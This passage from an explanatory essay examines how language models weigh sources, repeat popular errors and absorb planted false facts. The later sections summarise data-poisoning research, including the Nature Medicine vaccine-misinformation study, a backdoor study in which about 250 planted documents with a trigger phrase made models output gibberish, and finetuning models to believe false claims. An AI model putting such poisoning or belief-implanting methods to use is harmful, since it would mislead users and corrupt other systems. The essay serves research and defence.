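The correct answer lost its advantage when the model could predict the mistake. But in the smaller model, the correct answer still held 65% of the probability against the wrong answer that the rule would have produced, so a share of 43% doesn't mean that the model preferred that wrong answer. The model may just have become less sure of the correct answer, since the rest of the loss went to other wrong answers.

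When one side of a coherent disagreement is more common, the model follows the majority. The smallest model tested favored the false rule in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions used it, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had to outnumber correct solutions by much more to have a similar effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave 36% of the probability to the correct solution, which made up only 20% of the text.

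Models also failed to favor the truth over consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose. After training on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with consistently swapped names, the 86-million-parameter models preferred the true version of a new paragraph only 46% of the time.

The one exception was a false rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. This rule lost to the correct solution, whose share was 56% in the 86-million-parameter model and 63% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

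He also tried adding steps that checked an answer against a different kind of problem. The correct solution then beat the false rule in 60% to 71% of comparisons, depending on model size. He measured this only with pairwise comparisons, so it is weaker evidence, but it suggests that a false rule does worse when it has to agree with other things the model has learned. Such checks would expose some misconceptions, but others, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, predict so little that almost nothing else in the text contradicts them.

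These experiments can't establish what happens in a commercial model, and Krestnikov doesn't claim they do. Even his largest models are small by current standards, and their training covered less than half of the text. The precise measurements all come from artificial mathematics problems. The advantage over random errors may also depend on the network's design, since an older design with 413 million parameters gave the correct answer only 51% of the time.

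### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Popular misconceptions are the closest natural equivalent to a coherent false rule. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions by Lin and colleagues, tests whether models repeat them. Claims that are true only within a belief system, such as astrology, count as false. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect score by always replying "No comment". Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative.

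The best of the original models, a version of GPT-3 whose instructions encouraged it to be truthful, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could search the internet. Its answers were both informative and false 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the person. The models answered at a temperature of zero, which should have removed scattered errors. Many of the remaining errors were popular beliefs.

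The decline in truthfulness with size was sometimes large. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Larger models may be better at imitating popular beliefs, or the wording of the questions may have confused them. To find out, Lin and colleagues turned each question into ordinary trivia or common sense by changing one to three words. Larger models did better on these versions. Rephrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Truthfulness also declined with size in models that the researchers had not used to select the questions. These results make imitation the more likely explanation.

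The benchmark has several known problems:

- Its answer key contains mistakes. Two outside researchers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers they checked, though some of those disagreements were probably their own errors. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) later updated 238 entries because correct answers were missing or out of date.
- The original multiple-choice version gave away many answers. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. One trick is to reject any option that implies another, because only one option can be correct.
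- The replacement version, which pairs one true answer with one false one, still gives away some answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and the number of negative words. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Negative words helped most, since the truth about a myth is often that nothing happens.
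- The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned them in training.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most gave away the answer, which left 476 pairs and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52%. They don't always consider negative words a flaw, because "no" is often the natural answer to a question about a myth.

Current models probably answer most of the famous questions correctly. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the January 2025 post that introduced the two-answer version, estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already close to human performance on it. Later leaderboards are a poor guide to current performance. Namjoo and colleagues cite one that ranked Granite 3.3 8B, a small model, first in May 2026 with 66.9%, so it evidently leaves out the strongest models.

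Models may have more trouble with less famous misconceptions. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families gave wrong answers about autism myths 44.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for people. The models did better than people on claims that scientists have often debunked, such as that screens cause autism, but worse on whether autistic people have empathy or can keep up at school. This fits the idea that models do well only where many writers have corrected the myth. The comparison has limits, though, because the GPT model was GPT-4, which was already old, and about a fifth of the people had a close relationship with an autistic person.

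A model can learn the truth and still answer wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on questions designed so that a familiar association conflicted with the right answer. All four sometimes answered wrongly even though separate questions showed they had the relevant knowledge.

### Asking several models

Taking the majority answer from several models can remove mistakes that only one of them makes. But the models have learned from much of the same text, so if one has learned a common misconception from it, the others probably have too.

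Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this on five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every yes-or-no question 25 times, which gave up to 125 votes per question. The researchers tried a simple majority vote and four other ways to combine the answers, including methods that gave confident answers more weight. None of these methods consistently beat a single answer.

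On general factual questions, taking the majority answer from 25 attempts by the same model raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% and made almost no difference to three others. There were only 100 questions, so even the six-point gain could be chance. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the reported accuracy of combined answers was 5.7%, or two questions. The individual models had averaged between 10% and 28%, and guessing would have been right half the time. But the exam's makers kept questions that leading models had got wrong, so it was likely to include questions on which many models make the same mistake.

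The models also failed to predict events that happened after their training, with or without voting. This is weaker evidence against voting, because each model alone did no better than chance, and voting could not be expected to improve on that. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, cite a 2024 experiment in which a group of language models forecast about as accurately as a human crowd.

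Shared facts don't explain all the agreement between models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of random characters, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. The models also agreed on real problems they got wrong. When several of them failed the same question in a mathematics collection, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't help much, because it changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

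Abels and Lenaerts compared 18 language models with people on news headlines. Half of the headlines were real, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the groups, for example by replacing "men" with "women". Participants had to judge how likely each headline was to be real. To measure whether two participants made the same mistakes, Abels and Lenaerts used

Q = (ab − cd) / (ab + cd),

where a is the number of headlines both judged correctly, b is the number both got wrong, and c and d are the numbers that only one or only the other got right. Suppose that two participants each judge 60 of 100 headlines correctly. If their errors are independent, they should both be right on 36 and both wrong on 16, so Q is 0. If they are both right on 50 and both wrong on 30, Q is 0.875.

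The average was 0.855 for pairs of language models and 0.387 for pairs of people. The models were more accurate individually but gained less from being averaged in groups of eight:

| Group | Average individual accuracy | Accuracy of a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| Language models | 61% | 65.2% |
| The strongest language models | | 65.4% |
| People and the strongest language models | | 67.8% |

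Adding people to the group helped even though they were less accurate than the models, because they made different mistakes. Averaging preserved the models' prejudices. Nearly all of the models were more likely to accept real headlines as true when they described good outcomes for white people than for African Americans, and their average showed the same bias. For altered headlines about gender, only a minority of the models showed a statistically significant bias, but the group average did, because averaging removed some of the individual variation that had hidden a shared tendency.

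A mixed group reached 81.3% with a method that gave each member a different weight for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity. However, the method learned these weights from headlines whose correct answers were known, which is information a plain vote doesn't use. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the results come from one collection of headlines.

### Facts with few sources

For many facts, there are hardly any sources to average. Suppose that each source is right 60% of the time, wrong answers never coincide, and ties are broken at random. A vote between two sources is still right only 60% of the time, because it is tied whenever they disagree. With three sources, the vote is right about 74% of the time.

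Some facts are missing from the training text. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that you can estimate how often this matters by counting the facts that appear exactly once. Imagine a text with 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 200 of which are the only mention of that person's birthday. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. So the next statement from the same source should have about a 20% chance of giving a person's birthday that isn't already in the text.

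A well-calibrated base model produces birthday statements in roughly the same proportions as the source. About a fifth of them should therefore be about birthdays it has never seen, and it will guess nearly all of these wrong. This explains the 20% bound on birthday errors described earlier.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended this in 2025 by treating a base model as a judge of whether statements are true. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a higher probability than it would have as a random choice from all the plausible errors. They tested the judge, in theory, on an equal mixture of true statements and random errors. In the simplest case, they proved that

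generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ,

where generation error is the proportion of false statements the model writes, judging error is the proportion of statements it misjudges, V is the number of true statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. For a birthday, V is 1 and E is 364, so V/E is tiny. If the model is well calibrated, it can avoid writing false birthdays only if it can also tell true birthdays from false ones. Averaging can't provide this ability for a birthday that nobody has written down.

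Even the strongest models have many gaps in their knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall in economically important fields, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%. The benchmark's net score, from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 43, which implies that it answered about a quarter of the questions wrongly instead of declining to answer. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures don't represent performance on ordinary questions.

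### Outdated majorities and correct minorities

Averaging can fail when a fact changes, because most of the text may predate the change. Suppose 1,000 pages a year name the head of a company. If one person holds the job for eight years, 8,000 pages will give that name. A year after a successor takes over, only 1,000 pages will give the new name. The older pages were correct when they were written, so averaging has no errors to remove. A vote that ignores dates will choose the old name until the successor has also held the job for eight years, but a model can avoid this problem if it learns to connect each claim with its date.

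In other cases only a minority has ever known the answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If 80% of people say yes and 20% say no because they know the capital is Harrisburg, a majority vote will be wrong no matter how many people take part.

A method called the surprisingly popular algorithm, published by Dražen Prelec and colleagues in 2017, can sometimes recover the right answer. It asks people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Those who believe in Philadelphia might expect 95% to say yes. Those who know better expect many people to make this mistake, and might predict 80%. The average prediction is then

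0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92%.

Only 80% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than people expected, and the method chooses it.

The method works only if the people who know the answer also know that most others don't. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no sign that this is reliably true of language models. On their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of what the method recommended would have been right 80% of the time. On the other collections, the opposite answer would have been right about as often as a random guess.

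Ordinary text may still contain this kind of clue. Someone who knows that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg might add that many people think it is Philadelphia, while someone who believes it is Philadelphia has little reason to mention Harrisburg. A model that only counted the two answers would miss this difference.

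## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Giving better-informed voters more weight makes a vote more accurate, but someone has to know who they are. Developers don't usually tell a language model which of its sources are reliable. But the training text contains a clue, because some sources agree with the rest of it much more often than others do.

### How agreement can earn a source more weight

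Suppose an almanac and a web forum each state which of two rivers a town lies on, and travel guides and news reports also name the river. The almanac agrees with these other documents 90% of the time and the forum 60%. Given only the almanac's statement, a model predicts the other documents best by giving the almanac's river a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.33. Given only the forum's statement, the lowest possible average loss is 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 it would get by giving each river a probability of 0.5.

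When several sources disagree, the best prediction gives each statement the weight

log[r / (1 − r)],

where r is how often its source agrees with the other documents, and adds up the weights on each side. (This assumes that the sources err independently and that both rivers were equally likely to begin with.) The almanac's weight is 2.20 and the forum's is 0.41, so one statement in the almanac outweighs five forum posts that contradict it, though not six. A source that agrees half the time has no weight at all.

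A model that can tell almanacs from forums therefore predicts better if it relies more on almanacs. But r measures agreement with other text, not with the facts. If most travel guides repeat a mistake, the model gives more weight to a source that shares the mistake than to one that corrects it.

It's not obvious that ordinary training teaches a model to give less weight to unreliable sources. Training on a forum post rewards the model for predicting the post, including its false statements. Nothing in that step penalises the model for repeating them elsewhere. The model will give a source less weight only if earlier training has changed how it uses new text from that source.

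### An experiment with random tags

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) looked for such a change in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias, such as "xyz", so the model could learn who the alias referred to only from the finetuning text. Some of this text consisted of definitions containing a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings that meant nothing to the model at the start.

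The finetuning had two stages:

1. The model saw definitions along with questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, so if the definition named Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. Definitions with the other tag never did. An alias defined as Socrates might belong to someone who had lived in the United Kingdom.
2. The model saw only definitions, for new aliases and new people. Some carried the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, and no questions showed which were correct.

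The researchers then asked six questions about each person behind the new aliases, covering facts such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. The model's answers matched an alias's definition more often when that definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags began as random strings, so only the first stage can explain the difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it "small but significant", and it held up over 20 repetitions. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of these questions right overall.

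The model had learned to predict reliable and unreliable definitions about equally well, but it used the reliable ones more when answering questions. The unreliable ones still affected its answers. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition, even though every training question about the falsely defined aliases contradicted their definitions.

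In the second stage, the researchers also gave some definitions a new tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained. If the first stage had mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, the model should have done about equally well with the new and reliable tags. When the researchers combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

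A model can also learn a usually reliable source's mistakes despite evidence against them. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect on the model. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, false definitions with the reliable tag influenced the model more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

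Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some evidence about how this works. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, the pushes from a new definition and from its questions were more closely aligned if the definition had the reliable tag, so learning the definition helped more with the questions. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations to identify which tag an alias had come with, but it failed. This suggests that the source has its effect while the model is learning, and that the model doesn't look up the source when it answers.

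The effect became noticeable in Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, and also appeared in Llama 2. It weakened when the model processed more examples between parameter updates, but the model's general performance also got worse. The researchers used only artificial data and don't have a full explanation for the effect.

A similar experiment produced a much larger effect. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, finetuned the largest GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two fictional publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included a description with no named source that matched one publication's account, showing which was right. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

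| How often TechNews was right | How often the model's answer matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right three times out of four, the model followed it nine times out of ten, much as a weighted vote would. The two publications in this experiment contradicted each other directly, while each alias in the other experiment had only one definition. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that both results come from the same kind of inference, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because that would explain why other text agrees with it.

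### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

The style of a real document can serve the same purpose as a random tag. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts: date and place of birth, university, subject studied and employer. They wrote five biographies from each set, using the style of a newspaper for one set, for example, and the style of a novel for the other. After finetuning Llama 2 on these biographies, they checked which set of facts the model assigned the higher probability. If style made no difference, the facts in each style would get the higher probability about half the time.

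| Comparison | All five facts | Date of birth | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper beats novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Newspaper beats social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Scientific report beats novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Scientific report beats social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Correct spelling beats poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The averages are modest, and much of their size comes from dates of birth. Correct spelling gave no advantage for the subject a person had studied. The model barely distinguished newspapers from scientific reports, or social media from novels.

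When Li and colleagues reworded the test statements in the style of a novel, newspapers still beat novels 64.8% of the time, so the newspaper versions didn't win only because the original statements were also in plain prose. In Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. It also varied between models of similar size, from 57% in a Chinese DeepSeek model to 77% in a Pythia model.

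Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour features that are common in texts that agree with each other. They put invented newspaper names at the start of biographies, and two groups of newspapers gave conflicting facts about each person. For some people, the model also saw extra biographies, with no source, that supported one group's version. When these extra biographies supported both groups equally often, the model favoured neither, but when most of them supported one group, the model also favoured that group's facts about people who had no extra biographies. This happened even when the groups differed only in whether the issue number of the same publication was above or below 1,000.

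The same method changed the model's existing preferences. When the extra biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When they supported novels nine times out of ten, the model came to prefer novels.

These experiments show that agreement can create or reverse a preference during finetuning, but testing whether the original preference arose this way during pretraining would have been too expensive. Formal prose may also be easier to learn from. Even without conflicting versions, the model learned facts faster from newspapers and scientific reports than from the other styles.

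These cues help a false statement as much as a true one. Neither set of facts in the main experiment was true, yet the model usually favored the newspaper version. A model could therefore favor a fake medical journal over an accurate but misspelled forum post. Formal prose and correct spelling are also becoming weaker evidence of care, since anyone can now have a chatbot rewrite a text.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) provides some evidence that a respectable source matters less than this suggests. The researchers finetuned models on thousands of generated documents that asserted a false claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. They then had Claude rewrite the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none at all. This made no clear difference to how far the models adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the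 models somewhat less likely to adopt them on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic. Whether the documents stated the claim directly and were consistent with each other mattered more.

The two findings may be compatible, because Li and colleagues gave the model two conflicting accounts of each person, while the documents in *Believe It or Not* all supported the same claim. A source's apparent quality may matter mainly when another source in the finetuning text contradicts it. Signs of quality could also help a model group truthful writers together, and Joshi and colleagues propose that this grouping explains how models represent truth internally.

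### Naming the source during training

Developers often know which website a document came from, and they can include it in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how much a simple marker could help. They trained models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text consisted of useful biographies that each appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared no more than once, so the model had little chance of remembering them.

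This junk reduced the useful knowledge the models stored by up to a factor of 20, even though they saw each useful biography 100 times, as often as before. When they saw each one 300 times, they still stored only a third of what they would have without junk. But when Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token before every useful biography, the loss at 100 appearances fell to a factor of two, and the loss at 300 disappeared. Nobody had told the models what the token meant. The researchers compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia.

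The junk in this experiment was useless rather than false. The token marked biographies that appeared repeatedly, so the models learned to store text from a source that repeats itself. Wikipedia would benefit, but so would a propaganda site that published the same story a hundred times. When the junk consisted of many variations on facts about 1,000 people, it did no harm, presumably because the models could learn it quickly.

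Gao and colleagues used the method described earlier with real web addresses. They compared the resulting model with three others of the same size.

| Training | Training tokens | Average on ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| With further filtering of the text | 160 billion | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| With more text | 240 billion | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| With web addresses | 160 billion | 56.7 | 38.5 |

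Adding addresses improved the average as much as adding 50% more text. The gain on TruthfulQA is less certain, because Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and a three-point difference on this test could be due to chance.

It's also unclear whether the model learned which sites to rely on. Replacing every address with a random string worked just as well, so the model didn't need to know anything about the names. The strings still showed which documents came from the same site, which would allow a model to learn that some sites are more useful than others, as in the experiment with random tags. But labels describing each document's topic worked almost as well, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may have organised the material better without learning anything about its quality.

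*URLs Help, Topics Guide* also found that a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test results of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Quality labels did not have the same effect, perhaps because thousands of unrelated sites can share a score, while an address identifies a particular source.

Models can also become dependent on labels. In Gao's experiments, a model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3 when tested without them, well below the standard model. Gao and colleagues avoided this by leaving addresses out of the last tenth of training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a related problem with artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. This could be a drawback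 in a chatbot, since users' questions are often short.

### Filtering the training text

Developers can also remove unreliable sources instead of labelling them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, a perfect filter would have prevented the twentyfold loss, whereas the marker reduced it to twofold when each useful biography appeared 100 times.

In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, the filter kept the 70% of documents that a simple classifier rated highest. The average score rose by only 0.3 points, but the same classifier had already selected this text from a larger collection, which probably left less to gain. Models trained on the once-filtered text did better than models trained on the larger collection.

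Some filters of this kind look for pages that resemble Wikipedia, and others use a language model to rate how educational a page is. They don't check facts, so they can accept a well-written falsehood and reject a correct but carelessly written forum post. If the filter shares the language model's bias toward formal text, it will strengthen that bias instead of correcting it.

Removing a source from the training data also removes what a model could learn from it about people. Joke forums are a poor source of recipes, but their replies help a model recognise sarcasm. Labelling each document with its web address would let developers keep the jokes while showing the model where they came from. The address leaves the model to learn how reliable the source is, unlike a disclaimer that the document's claims are false.

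### Sources named in the prompt

The training experiments used small or old models. Tests published in 2026 include newer models, but most of these tests put the sources in the prompt, as a search product would. They measure how a trained model uses a named source, not how much weight that source had in training.

Models can recognise a label of a source's reliability. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) gave five models evidence with labels rating each source's reliability as high or low, then swapped the labels without changing the evidence. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and their decisions to search for more evidence changed in the appropriate direction.

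Models also distinguish between types of source without being given a rating. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed pairs of conflicting tables about an invented person, building or event to 13 open models, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the models' answers changed. On the whole, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

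Repetition overturned this ranking. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's conflicting table once, every model favoured the social media user. Repeating the table shifted the answers by 30 percentage points on average, almost as much as attributing the two copies to different users (34 points). Naming both users above a single copy shifted them by only six points, so the models were responding mainly to how often the text appeared rather than how many people supported it.

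Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but often not enough to restore the original ranking. Finetuning one small model and also telling it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Removing duplicates would also have worked in this experiment, but it can miss rewritten copies, as it does in training text.

Results were much less encouraging with real news sites. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then asked again after telling them that a particular site gave a certain figure. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. They used 132 news sites and a reliability score that combined several published ratings.

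A model that took reliability into account should have changed its answer more when the site was reliable. For every model, the correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was between 0.02 and 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. When the question and the size of the error were the same, the more reliable of two sites had more influence only 51% to 52% of the time. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, though both effects were tiny.

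Missing information about the sites explains only part of this, because the models also made limited use of the information they had. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering again, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. The models then changed their answers more for sites they had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.46, but the correlation between these changes and the sites' actual reliability was still only 0.09.

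Larger and newer models were better at recognising which figures would improve their answers, but no better at taking the site's reliability into account. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when told a wrong one, the highest rate of the models tested. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so these results don't cover the strongest current models. The test also assigned true and false figures to sites at random, so paying attention to the source couldn't have made a model more accurate.

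These results may differ from the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found because the tests were designed differently. Their models compared two sources side by side and had no knowledge of the invented facts. The models in the other test saw one site at a time and could often rely on what they already knew. It is also easier to tell a government agency from an anonymous user than to tell a good news site from a poor one.

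Some models are swayed by a source even when told that it is always wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions, along with another predictor's answer and a statement of how reliable that predictor was. Both models shifted towards the predictor's answer even when the stated reliability was 0%, though they should have rejected that answer.

Asking a model to judge its sources doesn't always help much. When *ConflictScore* (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, the model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

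If a test only rewards models for accepting new information, a model can score higher by believing more of what the prompt contains, without getting better at judging sources. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends asking the same question with a verified update, with a plausible false update and with insufficient evidence. Researchers could then count how often the model changes its answer when it shouldn't.

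## How much false text does it take to mislead a model, and do warnings help?

A model that relies on agreement between sources can be misled by one person who writes many documents that agree with each other. A single page can be enough in retrieval, as the hot-dog championship showed, but in training, planted text has to compete with everything else the model learns from.

### Planted text in pretraining

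Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of a model's training text with articles containing medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Nature Medicine, 2025). In one test, a four-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which one million (0.001%) came from articles with false claims about vaccines. Its output contained 4.8% more harmful medical content than that of a model trained on the original text. The altered models did as well as the others on standard medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Checking the models' output against a database of established medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful passages.

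False text that makes up 0.001% of all training text can be a much larger share of the text about vaccines, because most training text is about other things. Suppose that 10 million of the 100 billion tokens are genuine text about vaccines. A million planted tokens would then make up about 9% of the text on that subject. For a rare disease with only 100,000 tokens of genuine text, they would make up 91%.

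Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that researchers should measure the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training text. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents had a similar effect at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The same pattern held in finetuning.

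However, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In their main experiment, a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish. Ordinary text hardly ever contains such a phrase, so adding more of it probably does little to weaken the effect of the planted documents. By contrast, many accurate pages contradict false claims about vaccines, and a larger body of text contains more such pages. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could change what a large model answers about vaccines. It may apply better to subjects that nobody else has written about.

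### How deeply training can implant a false fact

A model might repeat a planted claim when someone asks about it directly, yet ignore it everywhere else. *Believe It or Not*, the study that finetuned models on false claims such as baking cakes at 450°F, used three tests to distinguish this from something closer to belief:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it.
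- Robustness is whether the claim survives when the model examines it critically or someone argues against it.
- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for statements it learned in ordinary training.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They put it in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. They also directly edited selected parameters, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F. Finally, they finetuned the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all describing a world in which the claim was true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because without them the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

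They implanted 24 false claims of four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports in the training text |
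| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Scientific knowledge, on inspection |
| Blatant error | The force of gravity falls with the cube of distance | Basic physics |

To test whether the false baking temperature affected answers on related topics, the researchers asked the model that had learned it to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. After prompting or finetuning, the answers usually fitted the false claim. Direct editing did badly, often changing one consequence of a claim but leaving others as they were.

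Finetuned models were more likely than prompted models to keep a false claim when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This warning was accurate for the finetuned models but only slightly reduced how often they gave the false answer. It had a large effect on models that had the claim only in their prompt. In another test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Finetuned models mostly kept the claim, often citing supporting details from the invented documents, while prompted models often gave it up. Claims implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, also persisted when the researchers gave it more computation for reasoning.

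Blatant errors were the exception. After finetuning, the model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to find the mistakes in a passage stating the law, it could identify the law as false. The model evidently still knew the true law, and the wording of the request affected which one it used. Its activations for blatantly false claims also differed from those for genuine knowledge, while its activations for more plausible false claims looked much like those for true statements.

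The results for recent events are weak evidence that finetuning changed what the model believed. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and used finetuning to implant the claim that they hadn't happened. A model with no information about an event like this would often have guessed that it hadn't happened anyway.

Consistency and directness mattered more than respectable sources or realism. An appendix to *Believe It or Not* describes an experiment in which Claude improved poor documents one feature at a time. The original documents had obvious signs of automatic writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". Making them look realistic helped much less than the other changes. This fits the finding that training doesn't favour the truth over a coherent error. It also suggests that carelessly forged documents can still be effective if they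 are consistent.

The experiment used tens of thousands of documents about one claim, all at the end of training, which is very different from planting a few pages among billions. It shows that consistent text can mislead a model in favourable conditions, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on the open web.

In November 2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried to get the same depth without training separately on each claim. The researchers finetuned a model on documents that each came with a block of facts, so that it would learn to treat anything in such a block as true. They used about 200 to 500 documents per fact. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the facts when a user argued with it. For comparison, they finetuned 25 other models, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact, and these resisted pressure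 better.

Together, the two studies suggest that a user can more easily persuade a model to drop a false claim it has just read than one it learned in training. A chatbot that has retrieved a false page may therefore correct itself when challenged, but few people challenge an answer they have no reason to doubt.

### The disease that didn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how false information gets into language models. She and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly made people's eyes sore and darkened their eyelids. In March and April 2024 they mentioned it in two blog posts. In late April and early May they posted two papers about it on a preprint server, a website for research that hasn't been peer reviewed. Chris Stokel-Walker reported this in Nature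 in April 2026, under the headline *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*.

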